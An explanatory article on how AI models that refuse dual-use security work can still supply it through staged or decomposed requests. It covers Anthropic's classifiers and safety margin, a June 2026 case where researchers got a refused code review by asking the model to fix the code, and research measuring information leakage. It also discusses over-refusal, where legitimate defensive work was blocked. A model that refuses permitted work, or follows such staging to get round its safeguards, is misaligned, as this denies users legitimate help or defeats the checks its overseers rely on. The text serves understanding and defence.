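# How language models that refuse dual-use work can end up doing it in stages

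## Refusals, dual-use work and requests made in stages

Large language models are AI systems that write text and code and, increasingly, carry out long pieces of work on a computer. The companies that offer them try to keep them from helping with some tasks, such as writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). A *refusal* is a model's decision to decline a request. A model can refuse in words. If it has access to a computer, it acts through *tool calls*, such as running code or changing a file, and it can also refuse just by not making them.

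Refusals are hardest to get right for *dual-use work*, which helps both legitimate users and attackers. The standard example is finding flaws in software. A company's security team that wants to fix the flaws may send a model the same request, word for word, as a criminal who wants to use them to break in. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article by the AI security company Irregular, gives the case of a question about exploiting a heap overflow, a common kind of memory error. The person asking could be a defensive researcher or a member of an organised hacking group.

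A model that declines a task when a user asks for it outright may still do much of it in response to a *staged request*, a series of requests in one conversation or project that are each acceptable alone but together amount to the task. People disagree about whether this counts as a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The dispute became public in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after learning of a report on the model's safeguards.

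### How a model comes to refuse

Developers use several safeguards because they assume each will sometimes fail. OpenAI lists three for its models: refusals learned in training, classifiers that run alongside the model, and offline abuse detection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the same three and also controls who gets access.

Safety training changes the model itself. The developer takes a model that can already produce text and trains it further on how to respond, which includes declining dangerous requests. The model acquires a tendency to refuse that depends on how a request reads. If a user claims to have permission for the work, the model can take the claim into account but usually can't check it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, Mythos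 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 does.

A *safety classifier* is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and can block them. Fable 5.1 has two stages of cybersecurity checks. First, a probe that reads the main model's internal activity screens all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long-running tasks that the model does by itself, because those tasks make widespread abuse possible.

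After a block of this kind, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place on most interfaces. The aim is to remove *uplift*, meaning whatever a user can do with the model's help that they could not do with the tools they already had. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of offensive capability, and the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. But those tests set openly offensive tasks, such as building an *exploit* (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known vulnerability, so the result is good evidence about direct requests but much weaker evidence about the same work requested in smaller, milder pieces.

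A developer can review usage later by searching its records for patterns of misuse. It may then close an account or improve a classifier, but by then the user has the answers. Anthropic wanted such records from its strongest models because "some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." Its examples were a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works, and larger campaigns of espionage or extortion. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic therefore required all traffic to be kept for 30 days. Customers in finance, health care and law objected, and the company dropped the requirement in September, as CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals looser safeguards, still requires retention for members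 without an exemption. The amount of history a reviewer can search therefore depends on the customer.

### What a single request leaves out

A *stateless safeguard* evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones. Suppose it scores each request for risk and blocks any that score above a limit. Every request in a series can score below the limit even though the finished product would score far above it, because nobody submits the finished product for scoring. Lowering the limit would block more of these series, but it would also block more people who wanted only one of the pieces.

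A *stateful monitor* checks the current request together with earlier ones, so it may detect where a series is heading. Anthropic writes that for the riskier kinds of dual-use work, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Even a complete transcript may not include this information, so more history does not necessarily reveal the purpose.

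The steps of a staged request all belong to one conversation or project. The earlier steps are normally still part of the model's input when it answers the next one, and a classifier that evaluates conversations, like the one on Fable 5.1, could in principle take them into account. *Decomposition* means splitting a task into separately submitted requests whose answers the user combines. No single conversation has to contain the plan, so detecting it requires records that span conversations. OpenAI reports that it has improved how the safeguards on its Astra model handle context across conversations, but a developer can't see what the same user asked another company's model.

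In its 2024 article, which predates the current models, Irregular warned that users can break a harmful query into steps that each seem benign. Its example was a port scanner, a basic tool for finding which network services on a machine accept connections. A port scanner is little more than a counting script joined to code that opens a connection. The company suggested that providers consider a user's history and the progression of their requests as well as each individual query.

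### Review, report and build

In software security, such a series of requests can arise without anyone intending to get around a refusal. A defender normally reviews a program's code for flaws, reports any flaw to the program's maintainers, and builds a demonstration, often called a proof of concept, to show that the flaw is real and how serious it is. The order varies, since many reports include a demonstration from the start, and maintainers may run one again later to check that their fix works.

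Risk rises along the sequence because each step leaves less for an attacker to do. A review yields a list of suspicious places in the code, some of them false alarms. A report identifies one real flaw and explains what it allows. A demonstration is code that triggers the flaw, and in its strongest form it is an exploit. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from much less, such as a public vulnerability report or even a security patch, and gives this as its reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits. It does not try to block all flaw-finding, because it shares the security profession's long-standing view that responsible publication of flaws helps the people who repair software more than it helps attackers. US government policy also favours responsible disclosure in most cases.

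Capability tests that Anthropic ran with safeguards off give some support for treating the last step differently. In one test, the model had to find a flaw in fully patched open-source software and then develop the beginnings of an exploit. Three models found something in nearly the same share of trials (78.7% for Mythos 5.1, 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5), but Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade, for seizing control of what the program executes, on 17 targets, against 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. In another test, which started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 in 131.

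A stronger model can help with the review as well as the build, at least when flaws are hard to find. The figures above suggest that it adds little to the review and a great deal to the build, but they probably overstate the contrast. The open-source test used only targets with a known crash, so it may hide differences in finding harder flaws, and reports on the next version suggest that such differences exist. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes a Mozilla engineer who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results on Firefox. Anthropic also says that an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

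"Building a demonstration" also covers a wide range. The open-source test has five grades, from a crash to full control. A crash may be all a maintainer needs to see, and it can fall far short of a tool that takes over a machine. A user who asks for a demonstration may not specify which they want, and a model that is good at the work may deliver more than the request required.

The label "review, report and build" describes a pattern in ordinary work, not a measured result. Success rates for other kinds of staged request, or for decomposition, may not apply to it.

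### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart. The right-hand column of the table gives the category for each step of the example.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 | Steps of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, hiding from security software, taking stolen data out of a network | Block | None, unless someone turns the demonstration into malware |
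| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until better controls on access exist | Building an exploit; the hardest reviews |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction | Most reviews |
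| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing flaws that someone has already identified, analysing logs | Allow | Fixing the flaw; probably writing the report |

Anthropic bases the categories on comparing what attackers and defenders gain. It prohibits some techniques that it concedes defenders regularly use, because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. The awkward category is high-risk dual use, which consists of things that security professionals do every day. These are risky because a good test imitates an attack.

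Review is the hardest step to categorize, because under the July scheme its category depended on how difficult the flaw was, which nobody knows before the review. A classifier that also checks answers can act once the flaw appears, but it would still need to estimate whether other models could have found it. Anthropic has since moved to a rule that is easier to apply. From September 2026, Fable 5.1 lets all users search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which much software is distributed. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. SecurityWeek reported the same division for Opus 5 in July.

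Anthropic's lists have no entry for writing a report. The closest benign entries are work on flaws that someone has already identified and high-level descriptions of cyber activity, so the table classes the report as "probably" benign. A detailed report on an unfixed flaw is more sensitive than either. "Bug bounties", in which companies pay outsiders to find and report flaws, appear under high-risk dual use, so the same report could fall into a different category depending on the setting.

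The build step counts as high-risk dual use to the extent that it involves developing an exploit. Pogorelec reported that Fable 5.2 still blocked exploit generation in November 2026. The Cyber Verification Program, which sets the rules for verified users, divides the step further. Its lowest tier covers checking whether a suspected flaw is real, and individual researchers can apply for it. Developing exploits requires a higher tier that admits only organisations. Reviewing code and patching known issues require no verification.

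A conversation that goes through all three steps therefore starts with work open to everyone and ends with work that Fable should block. If classification were perfect, the system would stop the conversation at the last step. In practice, the boundary falls in the middle of a normal job, and a small part of the build can look like a continuation of the review.

### The safety margin

Classifiers make two kinds of error. They miss some attacks, and the *attack success rate* is the share of test tasks in which a simulated attacker gets what the safeguard should have withheld. They also stop some legitimate requests, which are called *false blocks*. With a given classifier, a developer can generally reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

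Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use, so Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these requests even though, by its own account, they do not greatly concern it.

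The margin also works as a buffer. Someone who gets past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests in the margin, not the dangerous work beyond it. Anthropic classes such a bypass as minor. A reported jailbreak in which the model did something it normally blocks therefore does not by itself show that the model did something dangerous.

Because most code reviews count as low-risk dual use, a wide margin can stop a staged series of requests at the first step, well before anyone asks for an exploit. It stops defenders who only want the review just as often. Anthropic lets everyone search source code for flaws, which gives up some of that early protection, so more now depends on recognising a request to build an exploit.

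The published figures make it hard to tell how much legitimate work the margin blocks. At launch, Anthropic said that on average under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered any safeguard, including those for biology and other topics. That average covers all users, so it is a poor guide to how often security staff are blocked, since their work lies mostly in the area that the classifiers cover. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. In early testing of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Blocks would also fall if the classifier had begun to miss dangerous requests, so checking that claim requires an attack success rate as well, preferably one that includes work requested in stages.

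## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

The case that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 is the closest documented example of a model declining a security task and then supplying much of it. Researchers at Amazon found that the model refused to review code for security issues but agreed to fix the same code, which requires finding what is wrong with it. Their report is not public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, officials who rarely gave their names, and Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it at Anthropic's request.

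### Release and discovery

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of vetted defenders Mythos 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Those defenders belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Amazon was one of the programme's first partners and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

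Anthropic described extensive testing of the safeguards in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short trial. Another outside tester sent Fable harmful one-off requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable complied with none of them, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results are consistent with Amazon's findings, because the Amazon researchers made more than one request and the one that worked did not look harmful.

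Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. The government learned of it on Thursday 11 June. Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the cyber capabilities of every leading model worried him. Unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describe a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report. They say at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, but Axios does not name those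 companies or describe what they had found.

Amazon has said almost nothing in public. Its spokesperson gave several outlets the same statement, that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Its reason for testing Fable is therefore uncertain. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

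### What the researchers found

Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of flaws in their software, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Her account, Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the most detailed available. The researchers worked with open-source code that contained publicly catalogued flaws and with new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. Next, they asked the models to fix the code. They then turned the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work, through several further steps that were partly manual.

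Anthropic similarly says that Fable identified a number of flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. A second outside expert, Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs. He considered this "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information," GeekWire reported.

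The accounts differ on who took the last step. Moussouris says people created the test scripts from the model's output, and in Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) she said the scripts could become proof-of-concept code. Anthropic says the model produced the one demonstration. Both may be right, because a test that checks whether a flaw is gone often works by trying to trigger it, so the same code can demonstrate the flaw on any copy of the software that still has it.

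The case resembles the sequence of review, report and build, except that repair took the place of review. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, explains that the model had to find the flaws in order to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses. However, the report is weak evidence about staged requests in general. People did part of the work by hand, and all the flaws were already known. Moussouris also does not specify whether the requests belonged to one conversation, so the case might be closer to decomposition.

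### The order of 12 June

Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides give different accounts of what followed. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. A source on Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details.

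David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was the only participant on the government's side who gave his name at the time. He wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. By both sides' accounts, Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, and the model stayed online until that evening. The dispute may partly be about whether this amounted to a refusal.

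Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It prohibited the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and its story, published by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He relied on laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology with intelligence uses.

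Under US export rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as to customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. According to Herrera and Nolan, the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

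### The government's reasons

The reasons officials gave under their own names are brief and do not quite match. Sacks tied the order to the jailbreak and to Amodei's response. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that such assessments belong to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

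Unnamed officials were harsher, and one accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the problem. Others told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had failed to honour an executive order of 2 June, which directs agencies to set up a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government before release. Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to deploy Fable.

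The most serious technical claim also comes from unnamed officials. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Nothing Moussouris or Anthropic has said about the Amazon report supports this. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. The other companies could still have found such a workaround, but Fox Business gives no details.

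Several reported motives for the order have little to do with the bypass. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a single unnamed source who said the White House acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The White House said the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, over a foreign company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic revoked that access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. If even some of this is accurate, the Amazon report may have triggered the order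 without being the main reason for it. In that case, the severity of the order is weak evidence of how severe the bypass was.

Anthropic judged the bypass by comparing results, while one official focused on the strength of the model. The official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they do not exceed the bar that Mythos set. On that view, a modest result from a very strong model is a warning even if a weaker model could produce the same result, because the next person to use the technique may ask for more.

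### Anthropic's retests

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said it had seen a demonstration of the technique identifying a few minor, previously known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release one.

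Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and it published its findings on 30 June. It found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. For the single demonstration, it listed eight models that could produce the same code as Fable, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

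These results are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave an attacker little or no uplift. They also show that the safeguard was oddly designed, because if the classifier had caught the request to fix the code, it would have passed the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws.

The retests are limited because Anthropic ran them itself while trying to get its product back on the market, and it did not publish how many attempts each model needed. About 100 security professionals made a similar point about other models in an open letter that Kahn describes, but Moussouris's fellow signatories had not yet read the report when she wrote about the letter.

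A larger gap comes from the choice of code. Flaws that are already public, or that researchers have planted, are a poor test of what Fable can find and other models can't. Anthropic has good grounds for saying that the technique, as reported, exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. But the published results don't show what would have happened with harder code. Fable might have found flaws that weaker models miss, or the classifiers, which also check answers, might have intervened.

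### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. They also cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many experts in AI security say no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, when he let Anthropic give Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for technology ending up with the wrong users. Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, stayed offline. So for the Commerce Department, knowing who would use a model could make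 up for weaker safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Reuters saw his letter, and DW reported that the conditions included a commitment by Anthropic to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

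The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained in close cooperation with the government to target the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and these requests then go to Opus 4.8.

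The 99% figure applies to only one technique. Anthropic gave no figures for other ways of asking for the same work or for the increase in false blocks, so it is unclear how much protection the classifier added overall and how much legitimate work it blocked. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The claim that it can't be fixed looks too strong if the classifier performs as reported. The prediction about defenders was right, at least at first, since people debugging ordinary code lost some access to the better model.

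Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong." CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, but its judgement is public only in Anthropic's words. CAISI may not have been free to publish its own account, since Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop making its evaluations public. The judgement also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers got around, so it is not evidence that the new classifier is an improvement. Anthropic has not said whether CAISI tested the old safeguards before or after 12 June.

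Anthropic loosened the safeguards within three months. When Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, the company said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 later brought a further reduction of about 60%. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws, so a user can now ask it outright for the kind of review that Fable 5 refused to give Amazon's researchers.

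### Bypass or intended behaviour

The parties never agreed on what had happened. Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed the safeguards, because in her view they made ordinary defensive requests that a model ought to answer. She also told the Washington Examiner that they "were trying to bypass" the safeguards. The two statements are compatible, since a person can try to get around a safeguard and end up asking for something it should allow. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, writes in *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block this type of use.

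Anthropic's position lies between these positions and shifted during the dispute. On 12 June it described a "potential" narrow jailbreak. By 30 June it called the technique a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but maintained that the behaviour was a borderline case and involved only routine defensive work.

The categories that Anthropic published in July do not settle the matter either. Asking a model to fix code without saying what is wrong with it combines a benign task, repairing the code, with a low-risk dual-use task, finding its flaws. The demonstration is even harder to classify, because exploit development is high-risk dual use and Anthropic has not published the code that would show how close the demonstration came to it.

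A classifier that judges a request by its wording should have allowed this one, because it asked for a repair, but a classifier that judges the work the model has to do should have treated it like the review that Fable had just declined. Arguably, the refusal was the error. If weaker models would do the same review safely, Fable had blocked harmless work, and the researchers had only found a way around a false block. Anthropic came close to conceding this when it described the safety margin. But the margin exists because a classifier can't reliably tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, and a technique that works for easy flaws might also work for hard ones. The government withdrew its order without ruling on the question, and Anthropic blocked the technique but maintained that it had exposed nothing dangerous.

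## The view that a safeguard should be judged by what the user ends up with

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that the bypass had given Amazon's researchers nothing they could not have got from a weaker model. Some safety researchers would judge every refusal by what the user ends up with, because in their view a developer trains a model to refuse in order to keep something from the user. If a model declines a task but supplies parts that the user can put together, they would say the refusal has failed, even if each part looked harmless.

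Part of the case for this view doesn't depend on measurement. If people can get around a refusal by asking for the work in pieces, it mostly stops those who give up when refused, and they are probably not the attackers. Such a refusal can also give a developer false confidence, because a model that passes a test of single, openly harmful requests, as Fable did before its launch, may still supply the parts.

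*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper, presents the most developed version of the argument. It defines the failure, gives a way to measure it, and proves that preventing it makes a model less useful.

### Forcing an answer and inferring it

The paper distinguishes two kinds of adversary by their goals. A *security adversary*, the kind most jailbreak research assumes, tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. The attempt either succeeds or fails, depending on whether the output belongs to the forbidden set. An *inferential adversary* wants to know something, whether or not the model ever states it, and works out the forbidden answer from permitted ones. Success is a matter of degree, because an answer can make this adversary slightly or much more confident.

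A filter on the model's outputs can in principle stop any security adversary, because the attack has to produce a forbidden output that the filter can catch. An inferential adversary may succeed without one. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that "robustness provides a false sense of safety", because a model could resist every jailbreak and still give the information away.

They classify a user who gradually escalates a conversation from harmless to harmful as a security adversary, because the conversation still ends in a forbidden output. Their example of an inferential adversary breaks a request into questions and asks each one in a separate conversation. A staged request can come from either kind of adversary. If the last step asks the model for a working exploit, a filter can block that output. If the user takes the last step, as Moussouris says Amazon's researchers did when they turned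 the model's output into test scripts, the forbidden product may never appear in the conversation.

Some of the same researchers had made the basic point two years earlier in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023). They argued that a filter can ensure that each output is permitted but not that every combination of outputs is. They also conceded that the argument is weakened by how much the user has to know, including which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model that supplies the individual letters of a forbidden text reveals nothing, because anyone who can put them in the right order already has the text.

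So a fair test has to subtract what the user contributed, not just show that the model supplied all the parts. The 2025 paper proposes a way to do this.

### Measuring what the user gained

The measure is called *impermissible information leakage*. It applies to a question whose correct answer the user is not supposed to learn. Let p_before be the probability that the user assigns to the correct answer before consulting the model, and p_after the probability afterwards. Then:

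leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The logarithm measures how many times larger the user's belief has become. Its base only sets the units, and the figures below use natural logarithms.

| Belief before | Belief after | Log of the ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | −3.91 | −0.04 |

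The first two rows show why the formula multiplies by p_after. In both, the user's belief in the correct answer grows ninefold, so the logarithm alone would give them the same danger score. But the first user now has good reason to act on the correct answer, while the second still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by p_after makes the first case count a hundred times as much. Counting correct answers before and after would be simpler but would miss a user who becomes much more confident without changing their first choice.

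In the last two rows, a user who was already fairly sure gains little, and a user whom the model misleads gets a slightly negative score. The first gain is small because the formula subtracts what the user already knew, as was needed in the letters example. Because the second score is only slightly negative, bad answers barely offset good ones in an average over many questions.

The weighting also matters for work done in stages. Suppose a user's belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009, then to 0.081, then to 0.729. The three steps leak 0.02, 0.18 and 1.60 when scored separately, a total of 1.80, but 4.81 when scored as a whole. A developer who measured each step separately and added the results would miss more than half of the gain.

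In the Amazon report's case, the leakage calculated by the formula depends heavily on which user is considered. Researchers who planted a flaw already knew where it was, so their p_before was 1 and their leakage was zero, whatever Fable told them. Someone new to the code might have gained a lot from Fable if they had no other tools, but almost nothing if they also had Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. A safeguard judged by outcomes fails if its refusals leak, but it can pass despite a bypass that gives the user nothing new, so this standard is not always the stricter one.

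### The test on hazard questions

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on models from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They took their questions from Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice set that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept the 744 questions that at least one of two small safety classifiers flagged as unsafe (126 on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity). Those classifiers would have blocked anyone who put one of these questions directly to a model behind them.

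A small model acted as the attacker. It first answered each question alone, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option. It could then consult a much larger model up to six times before answering again. Safety classifiers screened each exchange, and the small model received no reply if any classifier flagged it. The researchers left out questions on which the small model was already almost certain.

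They repeated this with three small models and four large ones. For extra protection, one of the large models had been further trained to refuse, and another had undergone *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. For comparison, the researchers adapted an established automated jailbreak so they could score it the same way.

Both methods leaked information past the filters. Decomposition leaked more on average, set off the filters less often and took less time. It worked about as well against the two models with extra protection. The small models also changed many wrong answers to right ones, so they gained accuracy as well as confidence.

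The conference paper presents its leakage results as charts, but the preprint, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for an earlier and smaller experiment. On biology questions with one small model, decomposition leaked 0.95 on average and the jailbreak 0.43. With another small model, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. In chemistry, decomposition's advantage with the first model, 0.48 against 0.32, was small enough to be chance. The filters rarely flagged either method. In biology with the first model, they flagged an average of 0.34 interactions per decomposition and 1.15 per jailbreak, out of a typical six per attack.

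For scale, a user who starts with an even guess among four options and becomes 81% sure of the right one has a leakage of about 0.95. The average doesn't show that this was typical, because leakage has no upper limit when the starting belief is very low. A rise from 0.001 to 0.9 scores 6.1, so a few questions on which the small model began confidently wrong can pull the average up. The count of corrected answers avoids this problem, but it includes only questions that the small model first got wrong, so it can't show how often the large model's help turned a right answer into a wrong one. With four options, a model that abandoned its wrong answers and picked among the other three at random would be right a third of the time.

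Decomposition did best in biology. The researchers suggest that it did worse in cybersecurity because many of those questions depend on details in the original wording, which the small model often left out of its own questions. Some of the chemistry questions asked for a single fact, so they couldn't be usefully divided. The cybersecurity result may not carry over to staged requests, because when a user works in one conversation, the model can normally see the relevant code throughout.

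### What a guarantee would cost

If the failure is leakage, the safeguard should limit it. Glukhov and colleagues call such a limit *information censorship*. A developer chooses a maximum leakage, ε (epsilon), and a number of interactions. The safeguard meets the standard if expected leakage over those interactions stays below ε for any questions the user might ask and any starting beliefs in a specified range. Expected leakage is the average over the answers the model might give, since the same question can produce different answers.

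The limit covers only belief in forbidden answers, so the safeguard has still succeeded if a user comes away convinced of something harmless but false. This is one way the limit differs from standard measures of information.

Small leaks accumulate. The paper proves that if each interaction leaks at most ε, k interactions leak at most k times ε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. That term is needed because two answers can reveal more together than separately. Even when it is zero, a developer who wants to keep the total leakage over six interactions below 0.1 has to keep each one below about 0.017. Over 600 interactions, the limit for each is less than 0.0002.

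The paper's appendix illustrates the loss of usefulness with a simple mechanism that returns the model's real answer with a fixed probability and otherwise returns nothing. To meet the limit ε, that probability has to equal ε divided by the most any single answer could leak. If the worst answer could leak 2, about as much as in the first row of the table, and the limit is 0.1, the system can return 5% of answers. If the limit has to hold over six interactions, it can return less than 1%. A legitimate user gets the same share of answers as an attacker because the mechanism doesn't distinguish between them.

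Nobody would sell a product like that, and a better mechanism could withhold answers more selectively. But the paper also proves a limit on what any such mechanism can offer. What a legitimate user learns from an answer can't exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the leakage limit, ε;
- whatever the user wants to know that would still be uncertain to someone who knew the forbidden answer;
- whatever the answer reveals about permitted conclusions.

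Limiting what an attacker can learn does not affect a person who wants help with a tax form, because the attacker wants to know something very different. A maintainer may want to know which line of a program contains a flaw, but an attacker wants to know exactly the same thing, so the maintainer can learn little more than the attacker is allowed to learn. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is therefore most severe for dual-use work.

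The idea comes from research on privacy. Organisations once tried to protect people in published data by removing their names, but others could often identify them by combining the remaining details. *Differential privacy* addresses this mathematically by adding random noise to published results, so that no one person's data changes them much. This works well when researchers only want an average. In dual-use work, the fact that needs protecting is often the one the legitimate user needs, so obscuring it destroys much more of the value.

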